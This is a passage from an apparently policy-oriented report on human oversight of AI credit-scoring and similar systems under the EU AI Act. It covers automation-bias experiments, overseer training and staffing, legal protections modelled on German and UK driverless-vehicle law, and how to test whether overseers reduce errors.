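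The control group already did well, which left little room for improvement, and a sample of 93 can easily miss a small benefit. Still, a warning that raises confidence more than accuracy has a drawback, because an officer who feels sure of a refusal is less likely to ask a colleague.

Explaining how the system works may not be enough either. In *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), participants estimated the number of dots in 16 images, each with between 942 and 3,084 dots. They made a guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. The algorithm counted the dots in three areas near the edge and scaled up the result. Its estimates were far too low because there were more dots in the middle.

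The 1,263 people in the main part of the experiment were divided into four groups. One group saw an explanation with the sampled areas marked on the image, one learned the correct number after each round, one received both and one received neither. The explanation made people follow the algorithm less but did not improve their guesses, while learning the correct number did improve them. People who received both did no better than those who received neither.

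Biermann and colleagues think the explanation helped people recognise that the algorithm was biased, but did not help them make a better estimate themselves. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that explanation made performance worse. They are now more cautious, because much of that effect disappears when they exclude some implausibly low guesses. At the bank, an officer who learns that the model handles irregular income badly has reason to doubt a refusal, but she still needs to know how to assess irregular income herself.

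### A test of unconscious bias before the task

Employers sometimes use implicit association tests in training on unconscious bias. These are short sorting exercises that measure how quickly people link, for example, a racial group with high status. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) examines whether taking one helps people who screen job applicants with a biased AI.

In one experiment, 528 participants in the United States had four minutes per job to choose three of five candidates. Two were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the fifth was unqualified. Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, about 90% of choices favoured white candidates. When it recommended only non-white candidates, about 90%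 favoured them. Even people who rated the advice as poor often changed their choices. The AI's influence was much stronger than the Joint Research Centre found among recruiters and bankers, perhaps because the candidates were equally qualified and participants had few other reasons to choose between them.

Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could increase the selection of candidates who did not fit common stereotypes by 13%, which is not the same as a 13% drop in the AI's influence. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect only in combination with the status of the job, and none of the follow-up comparisons between groups was significant. Wilson and colleagues also do not report that the effect depended on what the AI recommended. The test may have made people stereotype less in general without making them better at resisting the AI. If the bank's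 system were biased in a direction nobody expected, such a test might not help at all.

### Practising on errors

Overseers may learn more from experiencing the system's errors than from reading about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite older experiments on industrial process control in which people who encountered errors during training later relied less on the system or checked it more. The "forced error" mode that the Spanish supervisor recommends would let the bank do something similar. In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, though this is a proposal, not a trial result.

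The dot experiment suggests that trainees should also be told the correct answer immediately after each case. But part of the benefit in that experiment may have come from participants using one image's total to estimate the next, and a past loan file is little help in judging the next applicant.

Feedback does not always teach people to doubt AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated a series of fictitious patients. An AI system had wrongly divided the patients into those who would respond well to a medicine and those who would not. Both groups responded equally, but the doctors struggled to learn this from the results.

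The bank rarely learns whether a refusal was right, so it would need another source of correct answers. It could use practice files that senior lenders have discussed and agreed on, or past refusals that it reversed after an appeal. Officers would then learn the senior lenders' standards, including any prejudices they share.

### Doctors who had already had AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had all completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

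Doctors who received error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If it all came from those three cases, the difference on them was about 28 points. Flawed recommendations substantially lowered doctors' scores even after 20 hours of training that included practice in criticising AI output. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial did not measure how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

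In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried adding help at the moment of decision. They randomly divided 72 doctors trained in AI into two groups, both of which could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three with planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light combining the ratings of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

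The bank could add a similar signal, such as by marking applications that a second model scores very differently. But a second model trained on the same past loan decisions would probably repeat some of the first one's errors, and the signal would miss them. The officers might also come to rely on the signal.

Colleagues can also influence an overseer's decisions. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* found that doctors in a simulated intensive care unit stopped unsafe AI recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop every unsafe one. A colleague could persuade a minority of the doctors to accept an unsafe recommendation. The researchers suppose that a short briefing for the whole team would have prevented this, but they did not test it.

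### Losing skill through disuse

Training can also wear off, and the AI system may speed this up. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 essay on industrial process control. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they rarely use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may be out of practice when she has to step in. She will also be stepping in when something unusual is happening, which takes more skill than normal work. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene in them.

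The bank's current officers learned to judge loan applications before it had the system. Officers it hires in five years may never have decided a loan without seeing a recommendation first. They would not have developed the same skill, and the bank would have fewer people who could teach them.

The best-known evidence that AI can have this effect is a study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel during the examination. The researchers looked at 1,443 examinations that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after.

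Critics replied that the study did not assign patients at random and that other things had changed. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the original rate. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials which concluded that colonoscopies with AI reveal more polyps, so a lower rate even with AI suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. The study gives hospitals a reason to watch for the effect but does not establish how large it is, or whether AI caused it.

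A hospital might accept some loss of unaided skill if patients did better overall with AI. The bank has less reason to accept that loss in an overseer, because it employs her to notice when the AI is wrong.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She added that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. People could also form their own view before they see the AI's. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a safer way of working may include a first reading without AI and a written record of that impression.

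At the bank, the officer could record "approve" or "refuse" before the recommendation appears. She would practise judging the file herself, and the applicant would still benefit if the system noticed something she missed. But having committed herself, she might stick to her first view when the system was right. No trial described here has tested whether either remedy preserves skill over several years.

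### Should overseers need a certificate?

A compulsory certificate would set a checkable minimum for "competence" in Article 26(2). An authority could ask for the certificate instead of trying to prove a state of mind, and an officer without one would have good reason to decline the role. German law already sets formal qualifications for the Technical Supervisor, the person who must be able to deactivate a driverless vehicle, but that job involves only one kind of machine.

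The main objection is that nobody yet knows what the certificate should certify. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course, and wrong advice still lowered their scores substantially. A general certificate would also be little evidence that an overseer understands a particular credit model, which the software company might change a month later. Yet the bank could cite eight certificates in its defence when a customer asked why nobody had noticed 20 wrong refusals a day.

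A better model is aviation, where a pilot needs a licence and also a rating for the type of aircraft she flies, which she keeps by passing regular checks. An overseer could learn some statistics and discrimination law once, then qualify separately for each system and requalify after a major update. The EU should probably not make even this compulsory until trials have found training that reliably makes overseers better at catching errors. Until then, the bank can set its own rule that only officers who have recently passed a test on the system may oversee it.

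### A training plan for the bank

| Element | What the bank would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lending first | Have new officers decide loans without AI for their first six months | Supported: experience gave radiologists and tutors partial protection. The six months are a guess |
| Course on the system | Teach its data, known weaknesses and what the score means | Only plausible: explanation alone did not improve estimates in the dot experiment, but officers cannot interpret the score without it |
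| Warning about errors | Repeat it regularly, with recent examples | Supported for more checking, but not for better decisions |
| Practice on planted errors | Give each officer 20 practice files a month and discuss the answers straight away | Supported by laboratory experiments, with mixed results for feedback, but untested in lending |
| Warning signal in each case | Mark applications on which a second model disagrees | Supported by one trial with 72 doctors |
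| Own view first | Hide the recommendation on 500 files a month until the officer has recorded a decision | Only plausible |
| Retraining after updates | Repeat the course and a short test when the model changes | Only plausible |

The monthly parts of this plan would add roughly 5% to the 1,000 hours that the officers already spend on reviews. At six minutes a file, 20 practice files for each of the eight officers take 16 hours. Hiding the recommendation in 500 files adds about 33 hours if judging a file without it takes ten minutes instead of six. A one-time, two-day initial course for all eight would take another 128 hours.

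If the bank can choose only one element, it should choose the practice files. The evidence for them is incomplete, but they expose officers to errors they might otherwise see too rarely to recognise, and they let the bank see early whether its training is working.

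## Giving overseers authority, time and legal protection

A bank officer who catches every planted error in training may still confirm the AI system's wrong refusals in real cases. Disagreeing with the system in training has no consequences for her, but in a real case she may need her manager's signature, have 60 more files to finish and know that overriding the system often can hurt her chances of promotion. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires the bank to give her the necessary authority, which a sentence in her job description does not do by itself.

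### Five powers that someone can check

Authority is easier to check if the bank breaks it into separate powers.

| Power | How it can exist only on paper | What an inspector could look at |
|---|---|---|
| Override one output | An override needs a long form and a second signature, while agreeing takes one click | How long each takes, and who has to sign |
| Stop the system | There is a stop button, but nobody could process the applications by hand | What happened the last time someone used it, even in a drill |
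| See the data and logs | The officer can request the system's record of a case, but it arrives after the refusal letter has gone out | Whether she can open the record from her own screen |
| Report upwards | Reports go to the head of lending, who decides whether the board sees them | What became of the last ten reports |
| Do all of this without permission or penalty | No rule forbids overrides, but officers who make many get poor appraisals | Appraisals, bonuses and transfers of those officers |

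Stopping the system causes more delay than using any of the other powers. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to judge a file without a recommendation, instead of six with one. Eight officers working seven hours a day could then decide 336 of the day's 500 applications, leaving 164 undecided. After a five-day week, 820 people would be waiting. A monitor who knows this will hesitate to stop the system until she is certain something is wrong, and by then many more refusals may have gone out.

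An overseer is more likely to act if she can stop part of the system. If a bank's lending software misreads the payslips of one large employer, for example, she could send only the applicants who work there to staff. Thirty applicants a day would take five hours of staff time. The bank should also rehearse shutting the software down completely, because it may find that the old forms no longer exist or that nobody remembers who may approve large loans.

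Access to records matters because a score alone seldom shows why the system went wrong. An officer who sees only "refuse, 580" may accept the refusal. If she could also see that the system had recorded the applicant's income as zero, she would probably look for the payslip. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs under their control, but it does not entitle overseers to read them.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer with reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, and suspend its use. A credit officer's written report may give the bank that reason, so a head of lending who wants to keep the system running has a motive to ask her to talk it over before she writes one. The monitor should be able to write to the board directly and get a dated answer.

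Penalties for overriding the system are the hardest to detect, since managers rarely tell an overseer that she overrides too much. Suppose a loan officer approves 20 loans that the system recommended refusing, and two of the borrowers stop paying. Her manager sees two bad loans with her name on them. If she had refused all 20, 18 people would have gone without a loan they could repay, and nobody would have connected that with her. It would be fairer to compare her 20 loans with loans that the system only just approved. If one in ten borrowers in each group defaults, her judgement was no worse than the system's.

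### How many overseers the bank needs

The bank receives 10,000 applications a month, or 500 on each of 20 working days. Two overseers working seven-hour days have about 101 seconds for each application. That is enough time to read the score and the main figures, but not to find out why an applicant's income fell.

If a proper review takes six minutes, 500 applications a day take 50 hours to review. With each overseer reviewing for seven hours a day, the bank needs eight overseers. The AI Act contains no such figure, and the six minutes is an assumption. The bank could replace it with a measurement by timing experienced lenders as they review a few hundred files without a deadline.

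Even eight officers are too few once leave and training are counted. Without absences, they work 1,120 hours a month. EU law gives employees at least four weeks of paid leave a year, which takes off about 93 hours a month across the eight. The training plan's practice files and reviews with a hidden recommendation take another 49. That leaves about 978 hours for 1,000 hours of reviews, without allowing for sickness or meetings. With nine officers, the bank would have roughly 100 hours a month to spare.

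The average also leaves out the extra time it takes to disagree with the system. An officer with an equal share of the work has 62 or 63 files a day, which take six and a quarter hours at six minutes each and leave her 45 minutes. If an override takes 15 minutes longer than a confirmation, because she has to call the applicant and write down her reasons, she has time for three a day. Eight officers could then make 480 overrides a month. If the system wrongly recommends 500 refusals a month, they could not correct them all, even if they recognised every one and felt no pressure to agree with the system.

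A bank that can afford only two overseers could have them read just the 3,000 recommended refusals. They would then have 5.6 minutes for each, but the 7,000 approvals would go out unread.

### Targets and quotas

Having enough staff will not help if the bank pays them to hurry. An officer with a target of 80 files a day has five minutes and 15 seconds for each, whatever the staffing plan assumed. Agreeing with the system is the easiest way to save time because it requires no phone call.

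Quotas for overrides cause different problems. Suppose the bank's managers decide that a good system needs few corrections and cap overrides at 2% of applications, or 200 a month. If there are 500 wrong refusals, at least 300 will stand. A minimum of 5%, or 500 overrides, might suit the system as it is now. But if the software company fixes most of the faults and only 100 wrong refusals remain, officers who look only at refusals would have to overturn at least 400 correct ones to meet the quota.

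The number of overrides is still worth watching as a sign of how well the system is working. If overrides double in the week after a software update, the monitor should look at the update first. The bank should not use the number to set bonuses or appraise officers, and should pay them a fixed salary for this part of their work.

### Protection in the Platform Work Directive

The AI Act contains no rule against dismissing, demoting or disciplining an overseer for doing her job. The closest protection is Article 87, which applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. Once the high-risk rules apply, it could protect a credit officer who tells the authorities that two people have been given work that requires eight. It would do little for a credit officer who has reported nothing and has only approved more loans than her manager wants.

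The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), goes further than the AI Act for people who oversee systems that manage platform workers, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Like the AI Act, it requires overseers to have the necessary "competence, training and authority" (Article 10(2)), but it specifies that this includes the power to override automated decisions. It also requires platforms to provide enough staff for effective oversight and protects overseers from being dismissed, disciplined or given any "other adverse treatment" for doing this work.

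Suppose a delivery company's system recommends suspending couriers for suspected fraud. An overseer finds that the system flags weak phone signals as false locations, and she reverses 40 suspensions in a week. If the company then moves her to night shifts, she can argue that the move is adverse treatment. A credit officer moved to night shifts after overturning 40 loan refusals would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

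Article 10(3) of the directive also requires a platform to take the necessary steps when its oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination. These can include changing the system or no longer using it. Workers' representatives take part in an evaluation at least every two years and receive the results, so a manager cannot easily hide them.

Article 10 does not say how many staff are sufficient, or who has to prove why a platform dismissed an overseer. It may also fail to protect someone who only signs suspensions. Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to suspend a worker's account, but the protection in Article 10(2) is for people charged with "oversight and evaluation".

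Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. An overseer should check whether her state has done so, for example in the list of national measures on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. If it has not, she generally cannot enforce Article 10 against a private company, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private parties.

The bank could write the same protection into its officers' contracts, even though it is not a platform. This could make it harder to remove someone who is bad at the job, because even an officer who approves every application is, in a sense, exercising her function. The contract could protect her from consequences for disagreeing with the system, but allow the bank to remove her from the role if she repeatedly fails a test with known answers. Someone outside the lending department should make that decision. The protection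 should also cover fixed-term contracts, since the bank could otherwise get rid of a temporary officer by letting her contract expire.

### The data protection officer as a second model

The GDPR requires public bodies, and companies whose core activities involve certain kinds of large-scale data processing, to appoint a data protection officer, whose job includes telling them things they may not want to hear. Under Article 38, the organisation must involve her in good time in all data protection matters and give her resources and access to the data. It may not instruct her on how to carry out her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management.

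She may have other duties if they do not create a conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (Case C-453/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that duties that involve deciding the purposes and means of processing personal data can create such a conflict. Under the same test, the bank could not appoint the risk manager who sets the refusal threshold to monitor that threshold's effects.

National law can protect a data protection officer further. If an employer in Germany must have one, it can dismiss her only for a serious reason, both while she holds the role and for a year afterwards. In *Leistritz* (Case C-534/20), a company had given its officer notice because it wanted to outsource the work. The Court held in 2022 that the GDPR permits the stricter German rule, as long as it does not undermine the GDPR's aims, for example by preventing the dismissal of an officer who can no longer do the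 job.

A data protection officer monitors and advises independently, but the organisation can act against her advice. The bank's monitor would need the same independence, and also the power to stop the system.

Freedom from instructions suits the monitor better than the credit officers. The bank must be able to tell officers which loans it offers and how much risk it accepts, or officers would treat applicants inconsistently. But it can promise not to instruct them on whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

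### Germany's Technical Supervisor

German road traffic law goes further than either model by legally defining an overseer and giving her duties of her own. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the Road Traffic Act in its May 2026 version, calls her the "Technische Aufsicht", or Technical Supervisor. Section 1d(3) defines her as the natural person who can deactivate a driverless vehicle during operation and approve driving manoeuvres for it. The rules apply to Level 4 vehicles, which can drive without a driver in an approved area and bring themselves to a safe stop.

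The German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), explains why the role was created. International road traffic rules required that a person be able to deactivate the vehicle. The government insisted on a natural person because it feared that an institution's internal organisation might interfere with carrying out the duties. At the bank, the same requirement would rule out naming "the risk department" as overseer and leaving its staff to work out who has to act.

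Section 14 of Germany's ordinance on driverless vehicles, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), requires the Technical Supervisor to have a degree or state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. She must also complete the manufacturer's training, hold the right class of driving licence and be reliable. The authority checks her criminal record certificate and driving records, and more than three penalty points disqualify her.

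The Technical Supervisor can use assistants who have no engineering degree but at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, if the vehicle's keeper (the person or company that operates it) consents. The manufacturer must train these assistants at least once a year, and each course ends with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Section 14 does not set the same yearly requirement for the supervisor. This seems to be based on the assumption that an engineer's knowledge lasts longer than an assistant's, which research on skill loss gives some reason to doubt.

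**Duties.** Under section 1f(2) of the Road Traffic Act, she must do four things:

- assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, and approve it if the data allow her to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic safety
- deactivate the driving system immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary
- evaluate the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any safety measures required
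- contact the passengers immediately when the vehicle has put itself into a safe stop.

Under the original bill, the overseer's first duty was to approve a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and supplied enough data to judge it. The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, added the duty to assess the manoeuvre. Without that change, the law could have reduced the overseer's role to clicking "approve".

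Section 1e(2) requires the vehicle to give its supervisor information that most overseers lack. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get round a crashed car, it must stop safely, propose manoeuvres and send the data she needs to choose. It must report any impairment of its functions immediately and signal early enough for her to respond. If the radio link fails, it must stop safely by itself.

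The law also requires the vehicle to check her orders. If a manoeuvre she has ordered would endanger anyone, the vehicle must come to a safe stop instead of carrying it out. But she and the passengers can always deactivate the vehicle.

She does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. The German federal government accepted that one person might supervise several vehicles, as long as she can still perform her duties for each. Neither the Act nor section 14 sets a maximum, so she could still be given too many. If 100 vehicles each ask for help once every two hours and each request takes three minutes, they create 150 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep two and a half people busy without a break. Several vehicles may also ask at once, for example when a main road floods.

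The keeper must appoint a suitable supervisor and provide rooms and computer systems fit for the task. Under section 10 of the AFGBV, the authority must revoke the approval of the operating area if it learns that deactivation is no longer assured. A keeper that economises on the supervisor therefore risks the whole service.

The vehicle's data record must cover the overseer's interventions, and the authorities can ask for her name and proof of her qualifications. After a safe stop, she must investigate what caused it and whether it was necessary, and document the result, before letting the vehicle continue.

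Neither section 1f nor section 14 protects her from dismissal or instructions. In that respect, a platform's overseer is better off.

### Who pays when a driverless vehicle causes harm

The German rules also make it less important to prove that the Technical Supervisor made a mistake. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a legal survey by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains how the rules work.

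German law presumes that an ordinary driver who causes damage was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. This presumption does not apply to the Technical Supervisor. She is liable under general tort law (section 823 of the German Civil Code) if she intentionally or negligently breaches her duties, and the injured person would normally have to prove that she did.

Victims rarely need to prove it, however, because the keeper is liable for injury and property damage without fault. The only exception is force majeure, which does not normally include a failure of the vehicle's technology. For automated driving, the maximum liability is double the usual amount, at €10 million for personal injury. The keeper must have motor insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. The 2021 bill also required the keeper's policy to cover the Technical Supervisor, so an engineer who takes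 the job has less reason to fear that a mistake will ruin her financially.

This division of duties suits companies better than individuals. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observed that the law concentrates responsibility on vehicle keepers and that a private person could hardly meet its demands. A bank is more like a commercial keeper than a private car owner, so this is not much of an obstacle to using the law as a model.

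Companies also complain about the burden of inspections and paperwork. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom calls a full inspection every 90 days disproportionate, because the vehicles continuously diagnose themselves. It also objects that keepers and Technical Supervisors have to submit register extracts that authorities could retrieve themselves. Dropping the extract requirement would not weaken the supervisor's powers.

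It is too early to say whether the role works. On 27 April 2026, the federal motor transport authority told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen were planning to start driverless taxi services there in 2026, so this may have changed. Under the Road Traffic Act, certain EU approvals can now also take the place of the German permit. In test operation, the AFGBV requires constant monitoring by an on-site Technical Supervisor, so the trials provide little evidence of how well one person in a control room can look after a fleet.

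### Britain's user-in-charge

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the "user-in-charge" is a person who sits in the car and could take the controls while an authorised self-driving feature is driving. During that time, she generally commits no offence through the way the car drives. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible to the regulator for how the car behaves. If the car issues a "transition demand", she has a set period to take over, after which she is answerable as a driver again.

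Germany's Technical Supervisor has duties because she oversees the vehicle, whereas Britain's user-in-charge has an immunity because she does not oversee it until the car alerts her. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the British Act gives responsibility to a licensed operator, which can be a company, while Germany wanted a natural person to hold it. The British approach makes it harder to blame one employee for an understaffed control room, but the operator must decide internally who acts when a car requests help.

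This kind of immunity would suit the bank poorly. Responsibility returns to the human when the car issues its demand. A credit system gives no such warning when it wrongly refuses a loan, so an officer who was responsible only after a warning would almost never be responsible, and she would have less reason to look for errors herself. The bank could reasonably offer a narrower protection by promising not to discipline her for missing an error that the information on her screen could not have revealed.

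### What lending, hiring and welfare could borrow

None of the four roles combines power, independence and legal duties.

| | Overseer under the AI Act | Platform overseer | Data protection officer | Technical Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed qualification | None | None | Expert knowledge of data protection law and practice | Engineering degree or technician's certificate, and manufacturer's training |
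| Power over the system | Override and stop | Override | None, only advice and monitoring | Deactivate and approve manoeuvres |
| Resources | "Necessary support" | Sufficient staff | Resources and access to data | Rooms and computer systems |
| Specific protection from dismissal or penalty | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal duties of her own | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory liability insurance | No | No | No | Yes, through the vehicle |

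The bank could copy much of this without a new law. It could appoint its monitor by name, list her duties, guarantee her the staff and data she needs, and promise her the protection that platform overseers have. The German rule on restarting is worth copying too. If the monitor pauses the system, nobody should switch it back on until she has written down what went wrong. Otherwise a manager could immediately undo her decision.

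Measures that give overseers information and time can also be used in other fields. A hiring system could flag any part of a CV it could not read, show the recruiter the original and hold the rejection until she has looked at it. Yearly tests with simulated faults would be possible in all three fields and would resemble the bank officers' existing practice with planted errors.

A safe stop is harder to transfer from vehicles to office systems. A vehicle can usually pull over and switch on its hazard lights, but an office that stops a welfare system may leave families without money for food. The safe option there would be to keep paying the previous amount until an official has decided. An employer that stops a hiring system could also stop sending rejections and leave the vacancy open. If the bank stopped its system, applicants would have to wait, which may be as bad as a refusal for someone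 who needs the money by Friday.

The German model depends even more on the vehicle's ability to detect when it is reaching its limits, which is why the supervisor need not watch all the time. A credit system that can flag a missing payslip will not flag its own unfair treatment of part-time workers unless its design identifies this as a fault. Somebody has to look for such errors, because a lending or welfare office that copied the German role and waited for alarms would miss some of the most important ones.

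A credit system should not be able to block a loan officer's decision in the way a vehicle can block a dangerous manoeuvre. A vehicle's sensors may show that the manoeuvre would hit a cyclist, but a credit system would block her decision based on its own assessment of the loan, which she is supposed to check. This would defeat her power to override the system under Article 14(4)(d). The software could still prompt her to confirm that she meant to approve €50,000 and not €5,000.

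The keeper's liability without fault and the insurer behind it are the parts of the German model that depend most on road traffic. Both build on a system in which every vehicle has compulsory insurance and the typical harm is an injury or a damaged car. Lenders, employers and welfare offices have no equivalent insurance for wrong decisions. A refused applicant usually suffers a financial loss or a lost opportunity, which the keeper's liability would not cover even if a legislature extended it to banks. A bank could buy insurance to protect its overseers, but the applicant would still need a legal basis for her claim.

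## Testing the oversight and reviewing the overseers

The bank can train its eight credit officers well, give them enough time and promise not to punish them for disagreeing with the AI system, and still not know whether they improve its decisions. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone, and overseers sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair. In the article's example, a hospital's AI system diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and its doctors diagnose 80% correctly. A doctor who overrode the system whenever she disagreed would bring the hospital back to 80%, so to improve on 90% she has to know which of her disagreements to trust.

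### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches at opposite ends of a range. In a checklist audit, an auditor checks whether certain conditions exist, such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether she has had training on the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

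Checklists are cheap, and auditors already use them for other products. They can also expose obvious gaps, such as an officer who has no permission to override. But the bank could tick all three boxes above and still have officers who confirm every recommendation. Langer and colleagues add that no checklist can be complete, because an auditor could always add another item on the overseer's skills or the length of her shift. It is also unclear how often to repeat the check.

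*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) breaks the AI Act's requirements for providers into a checklist of 94 items and 488 guiding questions, developed with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. One question on Article 14 is what tools the provider supplies to help overseers interpret the system's output. The checklist helps a provider collect evidence in an orderly way, but a recruiter could have excellent tools and still shortlist the wrong people.

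An empirical test lets the bank measure what it would have to assume if it used only the checklist. The bank could also use a test to compare two designs, for example by giving half of its officers a screen that explains each score. The drawbacks, according to Langer and colleagues, are that such tests need people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that the results may not hold for another organisation or after a software update. They also suggest that requirements may need to draw on reviews that combine many studies, because a single study may not be conclusive.

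They propose combining the two approaches, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. That would miss the worst cases, because a bank whose officers confirm every output may have clear checklist results. It would be better to use the checklist first, since testing officers who cannot override the system is pointless, and then run a test wherever wrong outputs can do serious harm.

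Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could later defend whatever it did as the best possible option. The bank can make that defence harder to use by giving a written pass mark to someone outside the lending department before the test.

### Relying on overseers only where they help

While the AI Act was still a draft, the economist Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, proposed compulsory tests of human oversight for every high-risk use. The simplest test compares actual outcomes with those that would have occurred without human intervention. If overseers make harm worse, add new biases or do not prevent harm, Walter thinks the law should limit or prohibit their involvement. In *The Parliament Magazine*, he asked for randomised controlled trials as part of the conformity assessment,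 the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market.

Walter thinks oversight can work. He cites a study in which people corrected many of an algorithm's mistakes in real cases. But he also cites a study of American judges, which found that far fewer people would have gone to prison, with no loss of public safety, if the judges had followed the algorithm's recommendations.

Walter's proposal differs from Ben Green's, which would stop an agency from adopting an algorithm until the agency had shown that the planned oversight works. Walter is more willing to keep the algorithm and remove the human overseer, which makes sense if the algorithm is acceptable without one. If it has biases that overseers cannot prevent, he too thinks nobody should use it in its current form.

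The final Act includes neither the compulsory test nor the option of dropping ineffective oversight, so a bank whose officers fail a test cannot remove them and let the system decide.

Doing the whole test during the conformity assessment would also be awkward, because the software company carries out the assessment before it knows who will oversee the system. The company could test whether experienced lenders can spot errors on its screen, but only the bank can test its own officers under their normal workload.

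Oversight may be worth testing for more than accuracy. The In-Mind article suggests that organisations first decide what they want oversight to achieve, which might include making decisions easier to explain or contest. An officer who does not reduce the number of errors may still be the only person an applicant can talk to. The bank could, for example, have test applicants call with new information to check whether the officer takes it into account.

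### Counting both kinds of mistake

An overseer can fail to correct a wrong output or wrongly override a correct one. Two rates describe how often she gets each kind of case right or wrong:

- The **detection rate** is the share of wrong AI outputs that she corrects.
- The **false override rate** is the share of correct AI outputs that she wrongly overrides.

Suppose the bank's system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and the officers correct 60% of the wrong ones. If they also override 4% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, they remove 300 errors and create 380.

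| | No officers | False override rate of 4% | False override rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that stand | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Correct recommendations that officers override | 0 | 380 | 95 |
| Total errors | 500 | 580 | 295 |

At a false override rate of about 3.2% (300 ÷ 9,500), the officers would create as many errors as they correct. A detection rate of 60% is therefore not enough by itself to show whether the officers help.

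The break-even point falls as the system improves. If the software company reduces wrong recommendations from 500 to 100, officers with the same detection rate correct only 60, and the break-even point drops to about 0.6%. Officers with a false override rate of 1%, who clearly reduced errors before the improvement, would now raise them from 100 to 139. The bank should therefore repeat the test after a major update, even if the update makes the system better.

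### When one mistake is worse than the other

The totals give equal weight to wrong refusals and wrong approvals. If all 500 of the system's errors are wrong refusals and the officers overturn only refusals, the officers correct 300 wrong refusals, but their 380 false overrides are loans to people who should have been refused.

| How the bank weighs the mistakes | Weighted errors without officers | Weighted errors with officers |
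|---|---|---|
| Equally | 500 | 580 |
| A wrong refusal counts double | 1,000 | 780 |
| A wrong approval counts double | 500 | 960 |

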